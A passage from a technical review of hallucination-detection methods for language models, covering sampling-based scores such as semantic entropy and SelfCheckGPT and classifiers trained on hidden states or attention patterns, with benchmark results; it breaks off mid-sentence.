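They tested these on 238 Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, nearly all about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so even random scores would have a high PR-AUC for finding sentences with errors. The table therefore also gives results for two harder tasks, finding the true sentences and finding entirely false sentences in passages that are not false throughout.

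| Score | Sentences with errors | Entirely false sentences | True sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.297 | 0.270 |
| GPT-3's average token log-probability | 0.832 | 0.389 | 0.540 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 | 0.585 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference model | 0.925 | 0.452 | 0.661 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model as judge | 0.934 | 0.532 | 0.671 |
| Same judge, with Wikipedia's first paragraph instead of samples | 0.936 | 0.653 | 0.731 |

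Sampling was clearly better than GPT-3's own token probabilities. On the first task it matched a check against Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia check was much more useful on the other two. Twenty samples may be more than necessary. With four, the judge's ranking of whole passages correlated with the human ranking at 0.764, compared with 0.783 for twenty.

Manakul and colleagues also tried scoring GPT-3's text with the token probabilities of another model, LLaMA-30B. The average log-probability detected sentences with errors with a PR-AUC of 0.754, barely above chance. This result adds to the doubts about HalluEntity, which also scores text with a different model from the one that wrote it.

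Because the judge looks for support, a true detail will look like a fabrication if most of the samples leave it out. This should be a bigger problem for the name of someone's second album than for a fact that every biography mentions, such as a profession.

### Long answers

Semantic entropy has the same problem, but more severely, because two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not help much because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, one sample may go on to describe the person's family and the next their career. Claim-conditioned probability is also meant to remove this uncertainty about what to mention.

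To solve this, a language model splits the biography into factual claims and, for each claim, writes six questions that the claim might answer. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The software calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averages it over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question amount to "unknown", the software assigns the maximum uncertainty.

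In a test on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, 45 of 150 claims were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better when the system could discard a fifth or more of the claims. The sample is small, and all the text comes from one model.

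The adaptation works, but it is much less simple than the original method. Each claim needs 18 new answers, or about 130 for a biography with seven claims, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers. Farquhar and colleagues say the questions are the main source of error, because they sometimes don't address the main point of the claim.

### Questions with several right answers

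Disagreement between samples is a sign of error only if the question has a single right answer. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from the question or the data, and epistemic when it comes from a model's lack of knowledge. Kang and colleagues tie fabrication to the epistemic kind. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not separate the two.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that this is a basic limitation. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers and $p$ the model's distribution, both after grouping by meaning. They split the model's total uncertainty into two parts:

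$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)=H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$$

The left side is the cross-entropy, the average surprise when answers come from $p^*$ but the model predicts $p$. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the entropy of the true answers. The second term, the epistemic part, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one.

If a question has one right answer, the first term is 0 and the second, epistemic term is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees epistemic uncertainty. With three possible answers and an entropy of 0.90, no answer can have a probability above about 0.64, so the epistemic term must be at least 0.44 whichever answer is right. When entropy is low, the model has put nearly all of its probability on one answer. That answer is probably right if the model is accurate on average, but Tomov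 and colleagues show that no strict guarantee is possible.

When several answers are right, even the first guarantee no longer holds. One of their questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that gives each a probability of one third is very close to the true distribution, and its entropy is 1.10. The entropy is the same for a model that splits its probability equally between three birthdays for one person, though that model is far from the true distribution. More generally, for any distribution $p$ there is a possible true distribution that it matches exactly and another that it differs from by at least $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of possible answers. No formula that uses only $p$ can distinguish the two cases.

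The proof covers semantic entropy and any other score that depends only on the distribution of answers. Tomov and colleagues extend it to scores based on disagreement between several models in an ensemble. If three models are asked to name a component of the fire triangle, and one always answers "heat", another "fuel" and the third "oxygen", their disagreement is at its maximum, yet the average of their predictions is almost exactly right. For probes on hidden states, Tomov and colleagues report experiments but no proof.

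These experiments use MAQA and AmbigQA, two sets of questions with several answers each. They estimate $p^*$ by counting how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. They measure how well each score ranks questions by the epistemic part, on a scale that works like AUROC. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, where each question is treated as having one answer. It scored 0.57 to 0.67 on AmbigQA and 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA. Linear probes also did poorly on MAQA, at 0.57 to 0.65, though slightly better than semantic entropy for every model.

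However, the epistemic part can be large even when a model fabricates nothing. A model that always answers "oxygen" is far from the true distribution, because it gives almost no probability to heat or fuel, but its answer is correct every time. The experiments therefore show that semantic entropy poorly measures how well a model's probabilities match the frequencies in Wikipedia. They are weaker evidence about how often it would flag a true answer or miss a false one. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models' probabilities approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

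Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, studied wrong answers directly and also found that semantic entropy tracks errors well on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. They trained a classifier to estimate how ambiguous a question is, and used that estimate to combine two error predictors, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. They measured how much discarding uncertain answers improves the rest, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, their method raised semantic entropy's score from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous.

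One of their example questions is how many levels Pac-Man has. Both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers, since the game has 256 levels but stops getting harder after level 21. Semantic entropy alone led to a predicted error of 73.8%, and adding the ambiguity estimate reduced it to almost zero.

Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The classifier gave the Pac-Man question a 53% chance of being ambiguous, not much more than the 44% it gave a question about the number of lines in a sonnet. On TriviaQA, the ambiguity labels themselves raised the score only to 0.673, less than the classifier's estimates did. The classifier may well be detecting other signs of error. The remedy also needs labels for both errors and ambiguity, so it is no longer training-free.

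Grouping answers by meaning may not always be worth the trouble. In the same tests, before any correction, the highest sequence probability among the samples did better than semantic entropy for Qwen3-14B on both AmbigQA (0.483) and TriviaQA (0.738). Nguyen and colleagues also found that the probability of one answer beat semantic entropy on short factual questions. But in the TriviaQA tests by Tomov and colleagues, semantic entropy equalled or beat sequence probability for all six models. Answer length may partly explain these results, because one-word answers leave little variation in wording to remove, whereas Farquhar and colleagues asked for full sentences.

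### The number of samples, the temperature and the grouping

Ten samples may not include every answer a model could give, and missing answers add nothing to the entropy. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that discrete semantic entropy at the usual sample sizes is too low on average when compared with an estimate from 100 samples. For programs written by GPT-4o, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) reports an average entropy of 1.22 with five samples and 2.23 with thirty. A threshold chosen for one sample size may therefore not suit another.

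Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. One of their corrections uses the number of species seen only once. In the sotorasib example, one answer in ten is the only member of its group, so the correction assumes that the sample covers about 90% of what the model might say and raises the entropy from 0.90 to 1.06. If all ten answers are identical, it leaves the entropy at 0. McCabe and colleagues propose a variant that came closer to the 100-sample estimate than this correction did. *SENECA* (2026) notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, so no correction can be perfect.

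The bias matters less for ranking questions than for setting thresholds. McCabe and colleagues found that estimating how many different meanings a model might produce, without computing entropy, detected wrong answers as well as or better than most of the more elaborate methods.

Temperature has a more direct effect on detection. At a low temperature the software nearly always picks the most probable token, so the samples agree whether or not the answer is right. In one comparison in *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy scored 0.548 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.773 at 1.4. *HACK* (2025) found that more false answers from Mistral models looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Farquhar and colleagues reported that their method was not particularly sensitive to sampling details. That may be true near their own settings, but it does not seem to hold over this wider range. *Improving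 Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that tuning the temperature works better than any fixed value it tried. Tuning presumably requires some example questions with known answers.

Grouping answers by meaning also requires judgement. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups because a year does not entail a particular day, so it flagged a correct answer as a possible fabrication.

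A looser rule could let a bare year match any date within it, but then the grouping can depend on the order of the samples. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, gives the example of "2000", which is compatible with both 1 January and 2 February of that year, although the two dates contradict each other. If "2000" comes first, both dates join its group and the entropy of the three answers is 0. If 1 January comes first, "2000" joins its group, 2 February starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with a strict rule for single sentences and a smaller model with a looser rule for biographies, because each worked better on its task.

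Chejarla also tested whether it helps to draw the extra answers from a different model. The experiment covered eight recent open models and 6,000 questions, including trivia, multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. Each method had to detect errors in the answer it would itself have returned.

| Method | Answers generated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a second answer from the same model, at temperature 0.8 | 2 | 0.679 |
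| Compare with one answer from a different model family | 2 | 0.776 |
| Semantic entropy | 3 | 0.733 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.784 |

One answer from another model was nearly as useful as ten from the same one. Chejarla explains that a model's own samples tend to repeat its mistakes, while a model from another family often makes different ones. Mixing samples from two models also improved semantic entropy at every sample size. Comparing answers across models helps catch some stable errors, but it requires running a second model, and different models can share a mistake. When Chejarla required a model's answer to match both its own answer to a reworked prompt and another model's answer, the 70% of answers that passed still included 16% of the errors.

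## The case for classifiers trained on hidden states

Token probabilities and resampling provide little evidence that an answer is false when the model repeats it in every sample. A trained classifier might do better, because it learns from labelled examples which patterns in the hidden states indicate fabrication, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

### SAPLMA

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced an early and influential classifier of this kind, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a model needs to represent whether a statement is true to predict what comes next. For example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to explain that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to other planets.

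They also suggested why a model would write a false statement that a classifier could detect from the model's hidden states. A model writes one token at a time and cannot take a token back. "Pluto is the smallest" is a natural opening, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but it is hard to complete correctly. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The model computes a token's probability before the software picks that token, but a classifier can read the hidden state computed after the token has become part of the input.

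To train SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell built a set of 6,084 short sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They generated most of the sentences from tables and made false versions by taking a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34 instead of 1. They ran each sentence through a language model and recorded the last token's hidden state at one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could combine these numbers in more complicated ways than a linear probe can.

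Each test used a topic missing from the classifier's training data, so the classifier could not succeed by learning facts about that topic. With the model OPT-6.7b, it classified 71% of sentences correctly on average at the best of five layers, compared with about 50% for guessing. With Llama-2-7B it reached 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when it read sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. This suggests that the false sentences did not simply look odd on the surface, though BERT probably also contains less factual knowledge.

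On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, SAPLMA's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and its best AUROC was 0.76. The classifier judged about 70% of the sentences true, although only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that it may accept any sentence that seems plausible. Using some of the sentences to choose a better threshold raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4, when asked whether each sentence was true, was right 84% of the time. A stronger model's knowledge therefore helped more here than access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

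Azaria and Mitchell also compared SAPLMA with the probability that the language model assigns to the whole sentence, using a few hand-picked examples. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first is short and common. SAPLMA gave the first a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

The extra layers in SAPLMA's classifier may not be necessary. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that linear probes often matched or beat SAPLMA and other more complex detectors. A bigger limitation is that SAPLMA scores one isolated sentence at a time. Azaria and Mitchell note that in a longer response, the hidden states may also carry information about earlier statements, some true and some false, so a classifier would have to separate the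 latest statement from the rest.

### Labelling the entities in long answers

Obeso and colleagues dealt with this by labelling individual names, dates, quantities and citations in answers that models had written. They first needed questions that would draw out many specific claims. Prompts from an existing set, LongFact, often produced vague answers, so they built LongFact++, which is ten times larger. It has about 20,000 questions on 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. It also has 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with references, and 500 questions about well-known American court cases.

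Each model answered the prompts at a temperature of 0.1. Claude 4 Sonnet then read the answer, extracted the entities and searched the web for each one. A real entity in the wrong context, such as a real year attached to the wrong event, counted as fabricated. Claude had instructions to be sceptical of very specific or obscure claims and to choose "Insufficient Information" if it could not confirm them. Claude sometimes returned entities that did not appear in the answer, so the software discarded any that did not match the text word for word.

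Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer. For each of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues trained on 8,000 long answers, whose labels cost about $5,600, plus 1,000 to 2,000 short answers. They used only 2,000 long answers for each of three other models. They released the labels, and others have started to use them. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), for example, trains detectors for whole answers on this data, counting an answer as fabricated if at least 10% of its entities are labelled "Not Supported".

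### Training the probe

The simpler of their two detectors is a linear probe that gives each token $i$ a score $p_i$ between 0 and 1. Its input is the token's hidden state at a layer about 95% of the way up the model. For Llama-3.3-70B, this is layer 76 of 80, and the probe has only 8,192 weights and an offset.

A difficulty in training it is that each label covers several tokens. Suppose the phrase "born in 2002" is fabricated, and the probe gives its four tokens ("born", "in", "20" and "02") scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. If training pushed every score towards 1, the probe would learn to flag "born" and "in", which are just as common in true statements. Obeso and colleagues therefore include a term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, that depends only on the highest score in the span $s$:

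$$\mathcal{L}_s=-y_s\ln\left(\max_{i\in s}p_i\right)-(1-y_s)\ln\left(1-\max_{i\in s}p_i\right)$$

The label $y_s$ is 1 for a fabricated span and 0 for a supported one. In this example the loss is only $-\ln 0.8=0.22$, because one high score is enough for a fabricated span. Averaging the losses of the four tokens would give 1.51, mostly because the harmless words have low scores. If the phrase were supported, the loss would be $-\ln 0.2=1.61$, and training would lower the score of "02", because every token in a supported span has to have a low score.

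The loss is also computed for each token separately, with much more weight on tokens inside labelled spans, so the penalty is small when the probe flags a fabrication that Claude missed.

The other detector also modifies the language model, using low-rank adapters (LoRA). Training leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, for example, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 262,000. Training adjusts $B$ and $A$ along with the probe, which changes the model's hidden states so that fabrications are easier to separate from true entities.

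The problem is that the adapters can also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limit this by adding a penalty for the difference between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of the modified model. They measure the difference as the average KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q,t)\right)$$

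where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adapters, $q$ is the prompt and $T$ is the number of tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty prevented nearly all of the damage:

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate against the original model | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
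| Adapters, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapters, penalty weight of 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

GPT-4.1 judged which of the two models' responses was better. Another way to keep the output unchanged is to let the original model write the answer and then run the model with adapters over it, but this requires a second pass.

A few examples suggest that adapters trained with very little penalty made the models more cautious. Llama-3.3-70B gave a wrong name for a referee both with and without the adapters, but with them it immediately added that it could not confirm the answer. Obeso and colleagues describe this effect as anecdotal and saw it only when they attached the probe to the last layer.

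### Results on long and short answers

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell shows AUROC, followed by recall at 10% false positives.

| Test | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.72 |
| LongFact++ | 0.73 / 0.34 | 0.74 / 0.37 | 0.68 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.70 | 0.93 / 0.78 |
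| HealthBench | 0.64 / 0.24 | 0.65 / 0.24 | 0.60 / 0.26 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.71 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.55 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| MATH | 0.78 / 0.43 | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.65 |

On long answers, the probes caught about twice as many fabrications as the training-free scores at the same false-alarm rate. Obeso and colleagues also tested both on HealthBench, a set of medical questions from the public and from health professionals that they kept out of the training data. The training-free scores performed worse there than on LongFact, but the probes did no worse. This is encouraging, although medicine was one of the subjects in LongFact++, so HealthBench tests the probes on a new kind of prompt more than on a new subject.

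The three models with less training data gave similar results on LongFact, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85 for linear probes and 0.87 to 0.89 with adapters. The probes also worked about equally well for dates, people and organisations.

However, the training-free methods in this comparison were fairly simple. For semantic entropy on long answers, the software cut the text just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning. The continuations might disagree only because they mention different things. The comparison leaves out two methods designed to avoid this problem, the question-based version of semantic entropy and claim-conditioned probability. Better training-free methods might have narrowed the gap, though it was large.

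Results are more mixed for short answers. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy had a slightly higher AUROC than the linear probe (0.938 to 0.918). The gap was larger at a 10% false positive rate, where entropy caught 86% of the wrong answers and the probe caught 76%. The probe with adapters beat both, with an AUROC of 0.965. On mathematics problems with the same model, semantic entropy also scored slightly higher than the linear probe (0.852 to 0.845).

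The choice of questions probably helped entropy on TriviaQA. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. A model that is right all five times has usually put most of its probability on the right answer, so this filter removes many of the true answers that entropy would wrongly flag. But they selected questions for Llama-3.3-70B in the same way, and the linear probe scored well above entropy on that model, at 0.95 to 0.84. Perhaps more of the larger model's remaining mistakes are confident errors, but the experiment does not test this.

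Obeso and colleagues also asked the models whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination. This gave an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models to answer this question, with adapters and labelled examples, helped very little. This is surprising, because a model answering a question can draw on its own hidden states too. Obeso and colleagues caution that other prompts or training methods might have worked better.

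Separate evidence suggests that probes trained this way pick up useful information. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the LongFact++ prompts with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label the answers. They trained one probe to locate factual claims and another to estimate whether each was fabricated. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model could keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores served as rewards in reinforcement learning.

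The resulting system fabricated 58% less than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model fabricating less in the first place, and 13 from retracting or correcting claims. The other 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the text that followed more accurate. So most of the benefit depended on keeping the probes running. Prasad and colleagues calculated the rewards from the original model's hidden states, so the model in training could not raise its reward just by changing its own hidden states.

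### Transfer to other kinds of answer

Long answers are expensive to label, whereas a short answer to a trivia question only needs to be compared with a reference, so it would be convenient to train a probe on short answers and use it on long ones. Obeso and colleagues tested this with linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. On long answers, probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers transferred better, losing less than 0.05 on short answers.

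They don't establish why, but long answers contain many claims, and each hidden state is affected by all the text so far. A probe trained only on short answers hasn't been trained to distinguish one claim from many others.

The mathematics problems were further from the training data, since their solutions contain no labelled entities. Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token and checked whether the final answer was right. The AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88 for Llama-3.3-70B suggest that the probes detect something broader than invented names and dates. Solution length may explain some of this performance, because a long solution has more chances to contain a high score, and models may write longer solutions to problems they are more likely to get wrong. But scoring each solution by its highest token entropy gave an AUROC of only 0.69.

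Other probes have transferred much less well. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* found that they did little better than guessing outside their training data. The variety of questions in LongFact++ may be one reason for the difference.

### Reading another model's text

In the most revealing transfer test, Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of five models and had each probe check answers written by the other four models. The probe's model reads the finished answer and computes its own hidden states, which the probe uses. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe checked its own model's answers.

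A probe on Llama-3.3-70B that reads an answer by Gemma-2-9B has no access to Gemma's hidden states or token probabilities. It cannot detect Gemma's uncertainty about a date unless that uncertainty affected the wording. It can only use what Llama represents about the text, such as whether the date fits what Llama has learned about the event, or whether models often invent that sort of detail. The probe may therefore be measuring the plausibility of a claim rather than the uncertainty of the model that wrote it.

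Two other patterns fit the explanation that probes rely on the detector's knowledge. Probes on larger models were better at checking text from all the models, although the larger models also had larger adapters. Answers from larger models were harder to check, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that these answers may contain correct facts that a smaller detector hasn't learned.

The remaining gap of 0.02 to 0.04 could come from a model's own uncertainty. A simpler possible explanation is that each probe was trained on its own model's answers, so it was better fitted to their style and typical mistakes.

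Other studies compare the two kinds of access more directly. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's exam answers were right. Neither had an advantage in judging its own answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes better than Llama did. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to find the exact token where a fabrication begins. On text by Mistral-7B, the best classifier using Mistral's own hidden states had a PR-AUC of 0.221, and the best one using SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, had 0.242. Chance was 0.005. With only 57 tokens in the test where a fabrication began, the difference is too small to show that an outside model is better, and two simpler classifiers did better with Mistral's own states. But the results don't suggest that detection requires the hidden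 states of the model that wrote the text.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a small advantage for a model's own hidden states. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only hidden states from reading the question. Overall, a model's own states predicted this no better than those of the best other model. However, the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so another model's states could predict the first model's success without containing anything about that model.

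Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, which grew from the early and middle layers onwards, but no advantage on mathematics. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about what a particular model can recall, but this information makes little difference on most questions. The probes never saw an answer, so the results are weaker evidence about detecting a fabrication once a model has written it.

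If a probe mainly judges plausibility, developers can use it on models whose internals they cannot see. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh and Paudel, 2026) tested seven open models as readers of other models' text. The readers' AUROCs differed by only 2.3 percentage points, even though the largest reader was 18 times the size of the smallest. This seems to contradict the finding that larger detectors are better. The tasks may explain the discrepancy, since some of the tests include a source document and the detector measures how much attention the reader gives to it. A small model may be able to compare two texts even if it could not recall the facts.

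*Grounding Probes* (2026) used a linear probe for the narrower task of checking whether an answer is faithful to retrieved passages. The AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894 across the different models used as readers. The experiment did not include a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, so it cannot show whether using a separate reader reduced performance.

Judging plausibility has a drawback, because a false claim can be plausible to every model. A probe on any model may accept a misconception that all the models have learned, or a wrong birthplace that they would all guess for someone.

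### Errors in the labels

All of Obeso and colleagues' results on long answers depend on Claude's labels, which they used for both training and testing. In one of several checks on these labels, people who could not see them searched for evidence on 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84%. With so few entities, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

They also took text from Wikipedia, had a language model rewrite it in a conversational style, and inserted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. Claude caught 729 of these, or 80.6%. It correctly labelled every error it extracted, and missed the others because it never extracted the relevant words. But it marked 15.8% of the entities in the unaltered text as fabricated or unconfirmed.

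That second figure is a problem because most entities are usually true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 entities are fabricated. At the rates in this test, Claude would correctly flag 161 of them and wrongly flag 126 of the 800 true ones, so 44% of the entities labelled as fabrications would be true. A detector that perfectly separated true from false would have an AUROC of only about 0.78 against these labels, because it would score the 126 like any other true entity. If 400 of the 1,000 were fabricated, its AUROC would be about 0.89.

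The probe with adapters reached 0.90 on LongFact and 0.93 on LongFact++ with Llama-3.3-70B. So either Claude raised fewer false alarms on the real answers than on the Wikipedia text, or the probes partly learned which true details Claude tends to wrongly flag. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Obeso and colleagues expect real answers to be harder to label than Wikipedia text. Claude was also instructed to be sceptical of obscure details, which would give a probe a pattern to learn. Token entropy involves no training and could not pick up this pattern, so some of the probes' lead may come from imitating the labeller.

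Relabelling 224 answers with another model, Claude Opus 4, slightly raised the AUROC of both main probes, so the results do not depend only on quirks in Claude 4 Sonnet's labels. But the two models come from the same developer and may well flag the same kinds of detail as doubtful. To rule out a shared bias, people would have to label many more entities.

The labels are also less clear when the text states a false relation between real entities, because Claude then sometimes labelled a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Long phrases like this were a minority, since half of all labelled spans had at most five tokens and 90% had at most 13. The comparison of dates, people and organisations has no separate category for false relations, so the probes could be much worse at finding them without much effect on the overall scores.

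## The case for uncertainty heads trained on attention patterns

A hidden state contains information about a text's subject as well as any sign that the model is guessing. A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by learning which subjects the model handles badly, which is little help on new subjects. Shelmanov and colleagues had this problem when they developed UHead. The heads they trained on hidden states began to overfit after one to three epochs (passes through the training data), and further training made them worse on biographies outside the training set. Some heads trained on attention weights had not started to overfit after ten epochs. In *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), an article from his university, MBZUAI, Shelmanov says that a detector using hidden states tends to "memorize which topics it handles well and which it doesn't".

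Attention weights contain much less of this subject matter, so it would be hard to tell from them whether a text is about a footballer or a chemist. The hope is that a model uses context differently when it guesses, and that the difference looks similar across subjects. RAUQ relies on the same idea but uses a fixed formula, whereas the heads in this section learn the pattern from labelled examples.

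### Lookback Lens

Chuang and colleagues introduced an early detector of this kind, Lookback Lens, in 2024. They reasoned that a model that puts most of its attention on the prompt is working on the task, while one that attends mainly to its own output is more likely to fabricate. For each token and attention head, Lookback Lens calculates

$$\mathrm{LR}=\frac{A_{\text{prompt}}}{A_{\text{prompt}}+A_{\text{output}}}$$

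where $A_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average attention weight on the prompt's tokens and $A_{\text{output}}$ is the average on the tokens the model has written so far. If these averages are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.75. Mistral 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token has 1,024 ratios, and a logistic regression combines them into a score.

The reasoning makes most sense when the prompt contains a document that the answer should follow. A prompt such as "Tell me a bio of" someone contains little besides a name, but attention to the name may still matter because it helps the model recall facts about the person. Shelmanov and colleagues object that the averages discard useful information. For example, the ratio does not show whether a token drew on the word just before it or on one from three sentences earlier.

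### Learning how one error affects the next

A wrong word can make the tokens after it look certain, which is why RAUQ passes uncertainty forward. In *Unconditional Truthfulness*, Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B which language has the most speakers worldwide without being an official language of the United States. The model wrongly answered Spanish. Only the first token had a low probability, so the uncertainty calculated from the token probabilities was just 0.06.

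They explain the problem with a simplified model in which each token is either true or false and depends only on the token before it. The probability that token $i$ is true is then

$$p(T_i)=p(T_i\mid T_{i-1})\,p(T_{i-1})+p(T_i\mid F_{i-1})\,\bigl(1-p(T_{i-1})\bigr)$$

where $T$ means true and $F$ means false. Suppose the first token has a 0.4 chance of being true. The second has a 0.95 chance if the first is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. The second token's overall chance of being true is $0.95\times0.4+0.1\times0.6=0.44$. The language model's output gives only the 0.95, because it treats everything written so far as correct. Nothing in the output gives the 0.1, and in a real model each token depends on many earlier ones.

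Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore learn this dependence from data. Their method, Trainable Attention-based Dependency (TAD), is a linear regression that estimates confidence in each token in turn. Its inputs are the token probabilities, the attention weights on up to ten preceding tokens, and its own confidence estimates for those tokens. During training, the target for every token is how closely the whole answer matches a reference. The earlier confidence estimates don't exist when training starts, so Vazhentsev and colleagues first train a simpler model on probabilities alone and use its estimates to train the final one. For the answer about Spanish, TAD gave an uncertainty of 0.75.

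Vazhentsev and colleagues scored detectors from 0 to 1 by how much discarding the answers they flag as uncertain improves the rest. Across eleven datasets for summarisation, translation, question answering and arithmetic, TAD averaged 0.545 with Llama-3.1-8B. Lookback Lens averaged 0.499, and the best training-free method, sequence probability, averaged 0.336. Semantic entropy averaged 0.212, but it used five samples instead of the usual ten.

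The advantage was much smaller on new datasets. On five question-answering datasets, TAD averaged 0.559 when its training data included the dataset being tested, and 0.434 when it was trained only on other question-answering data. Sequence probability, which needs no training, averaged 0.419. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained detectors on question answering and tested them on summarisation and translation, all of them did much worse than sequence probability.

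These results also cast doubt on the idea that attention-based detectors transfer better. On the unfamiliar question-answering datasets, Lookback Lens averaged 0.267, while two detectors based on hidden states averaged 0.312 and 0.316. TAD may have done better than Lookback Lens partly because it also uses token probabilities, which Lookback Lens doesn't use.

### How UHead works

UHead also combines attention weights with token probabilities, but it uses a small transformer to score individual claims. For each token, it takes the attention weights on the few preceding tokens and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position. These numbers don't directly identify any word. The best setting for Mistral 7B used two preceding tokens, which gives 2,048 attention weights across the 1,024 attention heads.

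A linear layer then compresses this list, $\mathbf{F}_t$, into a shorter vector. An answer contains many claims, so UHead also has to know which one to score. It does this by adding a marker to each token in the claim $c$:

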